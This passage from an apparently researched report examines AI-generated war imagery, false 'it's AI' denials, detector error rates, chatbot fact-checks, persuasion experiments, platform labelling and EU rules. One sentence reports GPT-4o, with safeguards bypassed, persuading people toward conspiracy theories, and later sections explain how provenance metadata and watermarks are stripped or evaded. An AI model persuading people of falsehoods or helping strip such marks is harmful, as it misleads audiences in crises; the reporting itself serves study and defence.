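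American military investigators reached a similar preliminary conclusion. On 11 March, Reuters (2026) reported that outdated targeting data may have caused the strike. The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that also blamed staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which appeared in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration.

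The US government had not formally accepted responsibility by early July, when the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. As of June, according to Airwars, the government had gone no further than saying the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base.

President Trump has given different answers about who bombed the girls' school in Minab. On 7 March he blamed Iran, but US Central Command declined to support that claim when asked (The Intercept, *U.S. Military Refuses to Endorse Trump Claim That Iran Bombed Girls’ School*, 2026). On 24 June he said it might never be known who was at fault (Pamuk and Singh, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*, 2026). In a Fox News interview on 14 July, he suggested that photographs of American munitions at the school "are AI" (Zhang, *Trump Shrugs Off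 Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*, 2026).

### The photograph of the graves

A few days after the strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. It was authentic, as Alimardani and Rigot report, citing a check by the journalist Malachy Browne. Airwars also lists photographs of the burial plots and video of the burials from several other sources, though most are Iranian outlets.

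Some of the doubts at the time were reasonable. Three days after the strike, IranWire, a news site run by Iranian journalists abroad, asked why boys had been at a girls' school, why state news agencies had used AI-generated images on the first day, and why there seemed to be far fewer graves than reported deaths. The building's layout explains why boys were there. A picture of graves being dug so soon after the strike would not necessarily show all of them, especially when many bodies were still unidentified.

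The question about AI images is harder to dismiss, because Iranian officials kept using them. *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran* (Alpert, 2026) describes a dramatic AI-made video of the children and the pilots, posted by Iran's embassy in South Africa. A fake picture of the funeral also spread widely, and a British MP shared it. Someone who had seen these fakes exposed had good reason to check the photograph of the graves, but not to call it fake before anyone had checked.

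Other people denied the strike without mentioning AI. One viral post claimed that genuine footage from Minab showed a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. DW found this claim to be false. Grok also misidentified the footage as coming from the Peshawar attack.

### Cases from other sides

Saeed Ismail fled northern Gaza at 22 and went online to raise money to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky decided he was AI-generated because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Image generators often garble text, but manufacturers who use English as decoration also do this. Alimardani and Rigot report that he spent hours arguing that he was a real person.

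People sometimes make a fake to discredit a real picture. In April 2024, someone used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. The altered image circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-made. An investigator, Tal Hagin, found the original, but the altered version continued to spread.

Critics of Israel have also made false accusations of this kind. In May 2025, a video appeared to show people cheering at an aid site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which was backed by Israel and the United States. Many people called it AI-generated, but Hany Farid found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the footage was real but deceptively suggested that Palestinians welcomed the foundation. Critics who called the video fake made a claim that an expert could disprove, instead of asking what the video left out.

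Russia claimed to have captured a town near Kupyansk, and a Ukrainian officer posted videos of himself walking there. RFE/RL's *'Not AI': Ukraine Fights To Debunk Russia's Battlefield Claims* reports that Russian sources called the videos AI-generated. Such an accusation is harder to answer now that Russian units and bloggers have put AI-generated soldiers into footage of real villages, because confirming where a video was filmed no longer shows that the person in it was there.

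### How detectors make mistakes

In October 2023, shortly after Hamas's attack, Israel released a photograph of a child's burnt body. A free online detector marked it as AI-made, and people who doubted Israel's account shared screenshots of the result. Someone also circulated a version with a puppy in place of the body and presented it as the original. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher, examined the photograph for 404 Media and concluded that it wasn't AI-generated, partly because its shadows and straight lines were consistent.

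A detector is a program trained on real photographs and generated pictures. It learns statistical differences between them, for example in the fine grain that a camera's sensor leaves. It gives each new picture a score, and its makers choose the threshold above which it labels a picture "AI-generated". With a lower threshold, the detector catches more fakes but also flags more real photographs.

Even a good detector can produce many false accusations when most pictures are real. Take an invented example with 1,000 pictures from a war, of which 10% are fake. The detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real pictures:

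| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Real | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 pictures flagged as fake, 45 (about 32%) are real. The detector classifies 95% of all the pictures correctly, but there are nine times as many real pictures as fakes, so even a small error rate on the real ones produces many false flags. The share of flagged pictures that are real would rise to 72% if only 2% of all the pictures were fake, and fall to 5% if half were.

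For the same reason, a detector's high score isn't the probability that a picture is fake. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that a detector had given the fake Minab funeral picture a 97% probability of being AI-generated. The detector was right, but Dawn also had better evidence, since the framed photographs beside two of the bodies were identical.

Someone who wants a picture to be fake can also try five detectors and post a screenshot from one that flags it as AI-generated. If each detector wrongly flagged 5% of real photographs, and their errors were independent, about 23% of real photographs would get at least one false flag.

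War footage is especially difficult for detectors because it has usually passed through several phones and platforms:

- Compression makes files smaller by discarding fine detail. This can remove the sensor's grain and leave regular patterns that no camera recorded.
- Cropping removes surroundings that could help someone identify the place. Users or platforms often resize the cropped picture as well, which means that software calculates new pixels from neighbouring ones and can leave traces similar to a generator's.
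- AI sharpening adds detail that the camera never captured. A detector may be right that AI altered the picture, but viewers may wrongly conclude that the event never happened. The added detail can also be wrong, which matters if it changes a face or the markings on a missile fragment.

If such damage raised the share of real pictures wrongly flagged as fake in the example from 5% to 20%, and the detector still caught 95% of the fakes, about 65% of the flagged pictures would be real.

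Journalists can often authenticate footage without a detector. A reporter for New Lines Magazine took screenshots from several points in a video of the Minab school and ran them through at least three search engines. The reporter found no copy from before 28 February, then worked out where the building was. This takes longer than uploading a file to a detector, but other people can repeat each step.

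### Whether doubt harms victims most

Alimardani and Rigot argue that victims suffer most when people come to doubt all evidence from a war. Any party can exploit that doubt, and a false accusation is useful if it lasts long enough for people to form an impression, even if it is later disproved. Afterwards, the people with the fewest resources have to prove what happened to them, as Ismail did, and as the parents in Minab had to when strangers called their children's graves fake.

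Individual cases can't establish who suffers most, on average, when genuine evidence is dismissed as AI-generated. Governments face this disbelief too. In March 2026, Netanyahu posted a "proof of life" video after people online had dismissed real footage of him as AI-made. But a prime minister can summon cameras and reporters, while a displaced man in Gaza may have only his phone. People who disbelieved the Israeli and Iranian governments about dead children were also disbelieving the children's families.

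Alimardani and Rigot also describe a physical danger. In June 2025, some Iranians thought their government was exaggerating the strikes, and many distrusted Israel's warnings to evacuate. Fake AI-generated alerts circulated alongside the real ones. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to this distrust, because the Iranian state had lied to its people for decades and Israel's warnings were often vague or arrived in the middle of the night during an internet blackout.

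People denied atrocities long before generative AI. Alimardani and Rigot accept this, citing Ethiopia, whose government imposed communications blackouts during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022. But they think AI has "democratized" denial, because anyone can now spread doubt without controlling a country's networks. This seems overstated, since anyone with a social media account could already call a photograph staged or old. Trump's changing answers on Minab also suggest that denial doesn't depend on AI. He blamed Iran, then called the truth unknowable, and then suggested that the photographs were AI-generated, so he would probably have denied responsibility without that excuse.

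A claim that real footage is AI-generated is harder to disprove than a claim that it comes from another place or time. If someone says that footage from Minab shows Peshawar in 2014, a fact-checker can look up that place and date, but the claim that it is AI-generated includes no such details to check. Before image generators, a search that found no earlier copy of a picture was good evidence that it was new and probably real. Now that evidence is weaker, because a newly generated picture would have no earlier copy either.

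AI also makes false claims that real evidence is fake look better supported. People can mistake a detector's score or a chatbot's answer for expert opinion, and Grok has misidentified real photographs from Gaza as coming from other countries. Actual fakes also make these claims more believable because people can cite them as examples. In April 2026, the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-made image of bloody streets in Tehran as evidence of the Iranian government's massacre of protesters that January. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the debunked image helped the government cast doubt on genuine evidence of the killings, although they don't quote an official who used it that way.

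Alimardani and Rigot propose protecting the people who record evidence and attaching provenance data when a picture is taken, so that its origin is on record before anyone calls it fake. This data could endanger witnesses in Iran by showing where and when they filmed. During the January crackdown, guards at Iranian checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. Alimardani and Rigot therefore recommend apps such as Tella and Proofmode, which let users encrypt evidence and control what identifying data goes with it.

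## Whether these outputs change what people believe

In the first two weeks of the 2026 Iran war, tens of thousands of mostly pro-Iranian TikTok accounts shared content that drew 145 million views, according to the analytics firm Cyabra (cited in Benson and Novoselsky, 2026, *Iran War and AI Fuel Fake Images*). This figure doesn't measure how many people were misled, because a view only records that a post appeared on a screen. One person can account for many views, and some viewers will have laughed at the post, scrolled past it or opened it to debunk it.

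Reports on AI in wartime often don't distinguish between a false output existing, people seeing it, people believing it, and people acting differently because of it. *The New York Times* established that such outputs exist when it identified 110 fakes. View counts are a rough measure of how many people see them. Measuring belief takes a survey or an experiment. Behavior is even harder to measure, and it doesn't always depend on belief. Someone may share a video of a burning aircraft carrier knowing that it's fake, and a family may leave home because of a warning they think is probably false.

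### Fact-checks from a chatbot

*@Grok Is This True?*, Renault and colleagues' study of fact-check requests on X, also includes an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a language model's fact-check made their beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. The researchers registered their design in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards.

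For comparison, Cameron Martel and David Rand showed true and false headlines to more than 14,000 Americans, half of whom saw fact-checkers' warning labels on the false ones. The labels cut belief in the false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%, according to *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026). These percentages can't be assumed to apply to Grok, because the two experiments used different material.

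Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when Renault and colleagues attributed it to Grok, but not when they attributed it to Perplexity. A chatbot's political reputation can therefore affect whether a correction works. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT and also found that portraying the chatbot as politically biased made it less persuasive.

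People also follow a chatbot when it's wrong. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, language models, had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, question a chatbot about each one, and rate it again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 with web search. One used left-leaning news sites and the other right-leaning ones. In the first study everyone used both chatbots, and in the second they chose one. The average changes in trust were:

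| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Wrongly calling a true headline false lowered trust in it by about a point, while wrongly calling a false one true raised trust by less than half a point. If the same holds for pictures, Grok did more damage when it wrongly said that AFP's photograph of Mariam Dawwas, the starving girl in Gaza, was taken in Yemen than it does when it accepts a typical fake. Calling a headline "unverifiable" also usually lowered trust in it, and in the first study it did so even for true headlines. A chatbot that declines to authenticate a real video may therefore leave people trusting the video less than they did before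 they asked.

The chatbots' politics made little difference here. Trust in false headlines fell by similar amounts whether or not participants thought the chatbot shared their views. For true headlines, the chatbot's politics mattered mainly when the headline was also far from the participant's views, and only in the first study. This seems at odds with the split over Grok, but these chatbots had no famous owner, and participants could see the evidence behind each verdict.

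Participants gave their second rating straight after reading a verdict, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The chatbots were also right about 80% to 91% of the time, partly because He and colleagues told the chatbots to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes. Fact-checks are usually unavailable in the first hours after an attack, so people who defer to a chatbot just as readily then will more often accept a wrong verdict.

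Older models were less useful. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of false headlines but labelled only 15% of true headlines as true. Reading its verdicts didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas reading fact-checks written by humans did.

### Conversations meant to persuade

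Other research tests how much a model can change people's views when instructed to argue for a position. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was often more persuasive than human debaters in short online debates if it had personal details about the person it was debating. This raised the prospect of propaganda tailored to each reader.

Larger experiments suggest that tailoring arguments to the individual adds little to their persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved ratings by almost 12 points compared with a control group.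 Tailoring arguments with personal information added less than half a point on average.

Conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. When the researchers contacted participants from the first of their three experiments a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Models were more persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence than when told to use storytelling or moral appeals. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is worrying in a war, where readers can rarely check a casualty figure or the name of a captured village.

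True claims are not automatically more persuasive in such conversations. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. With its safeguards bypassed, the model was as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it. People reading about a strike an hour after it happened are usually unsure what to believe too.

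All these studies measured opinions or beliefs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured behaviour. The researchers assigned 14,779 British adults to real petitions, on topics such as child poverty and nuclear disarmament, and had models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro urge them to sign. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

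The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The chatbot mainly changed the opinions of people who hadn't supported the petition, but it mainly increased signing among those who already had. A wartime propagandist might therefore get sympathisers to donate or to harass a journalist without changing anyone's mind. However, signing a petition takes very little effort, and the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot could get people to do anything harder.

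None of these experiments was designed to study a war. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested persuasion on immigration and the minimum wage, and the closest topic in any of the experiments was probably the nuclear disarmament petition. The 707 British issues may include some foreign policy, but an opinion on sending weapons to Ukraine is different from a belief about who shelled a monastery. People may hold beliefs about such events less firmly, because they have no experience to set against what they read, or more firmly, if their own country is fighting.

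### Audiences during a war

Research on real wartime audiences relies mostly on what people post. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, analysed 1,231 English, German and French tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. They found 60 tweets that called real media fake, 11 that correctly identified a deepfake, and another 85 that expressed a loss of trust in footage from the war.

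Many of the false accusations concerned a video in which Putin's hand seemed to pass through a microphone. A video artefact caused the effect, but users took it as proof that Putin was ill or in hiding. A few tabloids covered the theory, and some users then cited that coverage as evidence.

These counts don't establish that doubt was a bigger problem than deception. The researchers searched for tweets containing the word "deepfake", and someone fooled by a deepfake has no reason to use that word. The best-known fake of the period, the Zelensky surrender video, was also poorly made. The study excluded tweets in Russian and Ukrainian, so it mostly describes people watching the war from elsewhere.

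Some evidence supports the worry that warnings about deepfakes make people worse at recognising real media. The Ukrainian government had warned of a fake surrender, and people treated the deepfake as expected in 36 tweets, so the warning seems to have reached them. But Twomey and colleagues cite an experiment in which teaching people about deepfakes made them better at spotting fakes and 9% worse at recognising real media. Pew Research Center (2026) noted during the Iran war that few Americans feel very confident they can tell whether a picture, video or text is AI-made.

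More evidence does not always settle such doubts. Other videos followed Netanyahu's "proof of life" video, but Al-Monitor (2026) reports that suspicion continued even after a third, in which he appeared with the American ambassador. Some users compared his ears with those in older pictures.

In Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023, whether people believed AI fakes seems to have depended more on political loyalty than on skill at detecting them. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied 106 of the most-liked comments under a March 2024 post. The post contained an AI-made recording in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order an attack on civilians. About 82% of the comments expressed distrust of the post and 9% expressed trust.

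Only a tenth of the reasons commenters gave for their distrust concerned AI, so the distrust is weaker evidence that they detected the fake than it first appears. Over a third were about the man who had posted the recording, an Israeli news presenter. Another 16% came from people who accepted the recording as real but disputed the presenter's account of it. The recording didn't turn these people against al-Burhan. One argued that the army was right to occupy the buildings because its enemy would otherwise bomb them.

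Mohamed also found a case where the liar's dividend failed. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic leaked recording of himself as AI-generated. Of 105 comments, 91% expressed distrust of his denial and 2% accepted it. Many commenters pointed to overlapping voices and inside jokes that they thought AI couldn't produce. That argument was fair in 2023 but would be weak now. Mohamed acknowledges that comments are an imperfect guide to belief, since people with strong views are more likely to write them.

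No one seems to have published the most useful experiment, which would show AI-made images of a real war to some people but not others and compare what the two groups then believe. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) comes fairly close. It asked people without professional experience of AI or video production to judge whether 36 clips were real or AI-generated, but the clips showed film, history and the environment. Even with war footage, a test like this would measure whether people can spot a fake, and someone can miss a fake without changing their mind about the war.

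### The case for small effects

Alyukov and colleagues point out that planted propaganda misleads a chatbot's user only if the user asks something very specific, on a subject that reliable media have barely covered, and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. Most people don't ask such questions. Grok's public mistakes usually reach few people besides the person who asked, since its median reply gets 44 views. The covert operations that OpenAI exposed in 2024 had almost no real audience.

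People who do see a false claim have often already taken a side. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, writing about elections in 2025, argue that persuading large numbers of people is hard whatever the technology, and that cheaper production doesn't create more demand for falsehoods. The comments from Sudan fit this argument well, as does the demand for videos of Tel Aviv in ruins, if most of the people sharing them already wanted Iran to win.

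The large effects in persuasion experiments were measured in people paid to take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates getting people to engage with a chatbot from getting them to accept what it tells them. Most experiments test only the second, but a propagandist has to do both.

Alarm about disinformation can also do harm. Alyukov and colleagues cite research linking such panic to lower trust in the media, more doubt about accurate reporting and more support for repressive policies. The tweets about Ukraine contain small signs of this. In fourteen of them, users called for stricter control of the media, often defending the Ukrainian government's takeover of private news outlets as a response to deepfakes.

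I find this case convincing for settled opinions, such as which side deserves to win. It is weaker for people who don't yet know what to think about a new event, and they make a disproportionate share of verification requests. The experiments by Renault and colleagues and by He and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's verdict shifts the beliefs of people who read it. Even if the average audience is small, a false answer could still do serious harm if it reaches the wrong few hundred people at the wrong time.

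### When there is no time to check

In June 2025, Israel warned millions of people in Tehran to leave with little or no notice. Amnesty International called the warnings "sinister and fear-inducing". Fake alerts also circulated, some during a communications blackout, so residents had to work out whether a warning was a manipulation or the sign of a real strike.

The usual reasons to expect small effects apply less well during a live conflict. Political loyalty is a poor guide for people who distrust both governments, as many Iranians did. Some residents didn't accept the danger until they saw the results of the strikes. A false belief can also do harm within an hour, so it hardly matters that persuasion fades within a month or that a fact-check appears the next day. Bobek and colleagues found that even in ordinary use, people who ask Grok to verify a post do so a median of six hours after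 it appears.

A family that ignores a real evacuation warning may be at home when the missile lands, but if they obey a fake one, they may drive into a part of the city that is about to be hit. Because staying can be fatal, leaving may make sense even if the warning is probably false. But people can't leave every night, and each false alarm makes the next real warning easier to ignore.

A blackout also limits the spread of fakes, since an AI-generated alert posted online can't reach someone with no connection. But when a message does get through, people have lost ways to check it, such as contacting a relative across the city or reading a reporter's post.

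Alimardani and Rigot describe the confusion in Tehran but don't measure it. A crude forged text message could have caused the same panic as an AI-generated one. Nobody appears to have counted the people who stayed because they mistook a real warning for a fake, or who fled because of a fake one.

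## What platforms and governments require

### Payment

On 3 March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, X, which shares revenue with popular accounts, announced that it would withhold that revenue for 90 days from any account that posts an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing the AI. X removes repeat offenders from the revenue-sharing programme permanently. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* describes this as X's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI.

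X may catch an AI-generated video posted without disclosure through a Community Note or metadata that the generator left in the file, according to The Free Press Journal's *Crackdown On Fake War Footage*. Notes usually take hours to appear. X can still withhold payment at that point, but viewers may already have believed the video. The rule has no effect on a fake that has no such metadata and attracts no note.

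The rule is also narrow. X stops paying the account but doesn't stop it from sharing the video, as 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026) points out. The terms cover only AI-generated videos, so they would not apply to the AI-altered satellite picture of an American radar in Qatar, old footage with a false caption, or clips from video games. An account that discloses its use of AI can still earn money from videos of invented air strikes. The penalty doesn't affect embassies, volunteers and others who earn nothing from X, and it barely affects people who make their money by sending viewers to other websites. The rule also doesn't apply to Grok, which may misidentify the same video as genuine.

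No one seems to have published evidence on whether the rule reduced the number of fakes. X could most easily provide it, because it knows which accounts it suspended and what they posted afterwards. The man in Pakistan behind 31 hacked accounts could presumably have lost several of them and kept posting from the others.

### Labels

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted an AI-made video of ruined buildings under the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The page called itself a news source and had 161,000 followers, but the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. The video drew more than 700,000 views.

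A user who had reported the video took the case to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions. The Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, published in March 2026, describes how each of Meta's checks failed. Six users reported the video a total of nine times, but Meta's software never passed the reports to a human reviewer. The software sent the video to outside fact-checkers, who had more posts than they could review and never reached it. AFP had identified a nearly identical video as AI-made, but Meta extends a fact-checker's rating only to very close copies, and the added text may have prevented a match. Meta had activated its crisis protocol, but this did not change its automated moderation. Meta's policy staff looked at the video only after the Board took the case, and decided a label would come too late to be useful.

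Meta has three labels for AI-made or altered media, and outside the United States it also uses fact-checkers' ratings:

| Label or rating | When Meta applies it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Automatically to still images whose metadata indicate AI; to video and audio only if the user discloses it or policy staff step in | Tells viewers that AI was used |
| High Risk | Policy staff find digital alteration and a high risk of misleading the public on an important matter | Adds a label, and may warn people who try to reshare the post |
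| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs of AI | The same |
| "False" or "altered" | A fact-checker reviews the post, or Meta matches it to one already rated | Adds a label and can reduce the post's reach |

For video, Meta relies heavily on people who post fakes to disclose that they are fake. The Board ruled that Meta should have applied the High Risk AI label. It didn't call for removal, because the video was unlikely to cause imminent physical harm and because, in the Board's view, misleading people is not by itself enough reason to restrict speech. Some members thought a label was too weak and wanted Meta to reduce the reach of such videos as well.

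After the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta found violations of its rules on false identity and artificial engagement. It disabled three accounts, which also removed the page. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, Meta's tipping system, even though Meta's policies restrict earnings from posts that show conflict and damaged property. The Board thinks that enforcing the account rules could have prevented the harm. Such enforcement can probably stop pages run for profit, which tend to show signs of these violations, but not a sincere supporter who shares one fake.

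Meta responded to the Board's seven recommendations on 8 May. Khaled Mansour, who co-chairs the Board, reports in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta declined to write a separate set of rules for AI content. It said that one recommendation was already part of its work and that it had partly implemented three. It was still studying whether two others were feasible, including more frequent use of the High Risk labels. Mansour adds that some earlier recommendations have been under study for more than two years.

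YouTube also relies largely on creators to disclose realistic AI-made scenes, and shows a more prominent label on videos about sensitive subjects such as news. TikTok requires labels too, and bans AI content that misleadingly depicts a crisis such as a war. Enforcing the ban depends on someone recognising the fake, and the Haifa video seems to have started on TikTok.

An accurate AI label can also mislead. In June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged that the video was probably AI-generated, but Israel had in fact attacked the prison. Viewers who saw only a "made with AI" label might have concluded that the attack was invented. A better label would have said that the attack happened but that this was not footage of it. Writing that label requires a person who knows both facts.

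### Marks inside the file

Automatic labels depend on marks that a generator leaves in its output. The main standard for metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that includes Meta. When a camera or generator that follows the standard saves a file, it attaches a record of the tool used and any edits. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file's contents change, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A platform can then check the signature and recompute the hash. The check fails if someone has altered the picture or the record.

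A provenance record is much easier to delete than to forge. Taking a screenshot or recording a video as it plays on a screen creates a new file without the original metadata, and platforms often discard metadata when they compress uploads. Even a valid record doesn't prove that the event shown was real. If someone films a screen showing a fake air strike with a C2PA camera, the camera will still attach a valid record to the footage.

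A hidden watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. Google's SynthID changes a picture's pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a program trained to recognise the pattern later checks for it. For text, SynthID uses a secret key to influence the model's choice among likely next tokens, which leaves a statistical trace over a long passage. A short post may contain too few tokens to test, and paraphrasing can erase the trace.

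Hidden watermarks in pictures usually survive a screenshot and moderate compression, so a detector could still find one in the picture of a bloodstained schoolbag that an Iranian embassy posted after the Minab strike. Heavy editing or running the picture through another generator can destroy them. A SynthID detector recognises only SynthID watermarks, so a negative result doesn't rule out that another AI tool made the picture. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can turn the watermarking off.

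A watermark may not reveal what AI changed. A mark in one of the Russian flag-raising videos would give an analyst good reason to distrust the video, but the analyst would still have to find the soldier AI had added.

Even large companies don't mark all the AI-generated content they could. The Oversight Board cites a study in which only some of the pictures and videos made with Meta's own AI tools had C2PA records and proper labels.

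### How X chooses Community Notes

Marks help software recognise a fake, while Community Notes depend on people. A volunteer writes a note and others rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X doesn't simply count the votes, because whichever side had more raters would then win. Its published method fits a model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

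The program estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings, by finding which people tend to like the same notes. Suppose 80 of a note's 100 raters share a viewpoint and all find the note helpful, while the other 20 hold the opposite viewpoint and all reject it. The simple average is 80%, but the program attributes much of that approval to the shared viewpoint and estimates that an evenly divided audience would rate the note at roughly 50%. X generally displays a note only when its helpfulness score reaches about 0.4 on the program's own scale. The program also pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings, so a new note isn't displayed until more people have rated it.

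This works best when people who disagree about a war can still agree about a video. Supporters of Israel and of Iran may both accept that an airport video is fake, but they are less likely to agree on a note about who bombed a school, even if the evidence is good. The viewpoint scale may also fit some wars badly. If it was learned mainly from arguments about American politics, it may not separate supporters of India from supporters of Pakistan, and a note supported by only one side could look like a consensus.

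According to Wack and Warren, X hides notes that defend a post as accurate. It stopped giving such notes a status in March 2022, after raters kept marking them as unnecessary. X changed the rating form that October and brought the notes back by the end of November, but without the "helpful" status that a note needs to appear under a post. Other raters can see them as background, and X plans to make them eligible for that status eventually.

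The raters' position was reasonable, since most accurate posts don't need a note. But the photograph of the children's graves in Minab needed one because strangers were calling it AI-generated. Under X's rule, volunteers could attach a visible note to the accusation but not to the photograph. Professional fact-checkers also concentrate on falsehoods. According to figures that Wack and Warren cite, only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's have a verdict of true or mostly true.

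### Notes written by AI

X now lets outside developers submit notes written by AI, which human volunteers then rate. Li and Bakker tested this on live posts for three months in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Their program read each post, including any pictures and video, searched the web and X, decided whether a note was needed, wrote one if so, and checked its links. They compared its 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

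AI and human notes got about the same score from X, 0.25 and 0.24. But AI writers are allowed to write a note only after users have flagged a post, so their notes arrived later and got fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for human notes). To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Politically neutral raters were about 10 percentage points more likely to rate an AI note helpful than a human one, and raters on the left and the right also gave AI notes higher ratings on average.

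These results are encouraging for written claims, but the advantage was smallest for posts about AI-generated content, the category that includes fake war footage. Raters can also find an incorrect note helpful, particularly in the first hours after an attack, when nobody has better information. The average scores were well below 0.4, so many notes of both kinds presumably never appeared.

AI-written notes could also make Grok's evidence weaker than it looks. If another model had written the note Grok kept citing about the fake airport video, Grok would have been relying on that model's research, although human raters would still have approved the note.

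### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to add detectable, machine-readable marks to generated text, images, audio and video. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility.

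An amendment in force since 27 July gave systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement. Systems released from that date on had no grace period. The amendment's text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies that violate the requirement can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

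The Act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic depictions of places and events as well as fake videos of real people, so the Haifa video would qualify. An obviously impossible scene, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, would not. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) takes that example from official guidance. Openly satirical works such as Iran's Lego cartoons need only a discreet disclosure, if they count as deepfakes at all.

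Several of the people and companies that spread war fakes fall outside these duties:

- Someone who makes a fake privately and not for work is not a deployer. A man who runs accounts for profit probably is one, while a volunteer who posts the same video out of loyalty to Iran probably isn't.
- Platforms that only pass on other people's content aren't deployers either, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission encourages them to preserve marks but can't use Article 50 to make them do so.
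- A chatbot's news summary doesn't need the public-interest disclosure if only the person who asked can see it. That example doesn't settle how the rule applies to Grok's public replies.
- The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry might argue that its propaganda qualifies.

The Act covers a deployer outside the EU who posts a deepfake on the open internet and can foresee that Europeans will see it. But a regulator would have trouble identifying the soldiers who edited a flag-raising video near Dobropillya, let alone collecting a fine from them. The duty on providers is easier to enforce, because the big AI companies sell to Europeans and have revenue to lose.

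As more legitimate generators comply with marking rules, people may start to treat unmarked videos as real. DLA Piper warns against this, since someone may have removed the mark, ordinary processing may have degraded it, or the file may be older than the rule.

### The EU's powers over platforms

The Digital Services Act covers the platforms that the AI Act leaves out. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create, and the law suggests prominent labels on deepfakes as one measure. The law's crisis provision applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or health in the EU. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the European Commission can then require these platforms to examine how they contribute to the threat and to take proportionate measures. The platforms choose the measures, which can be required for up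 to three months, with one possible extension.

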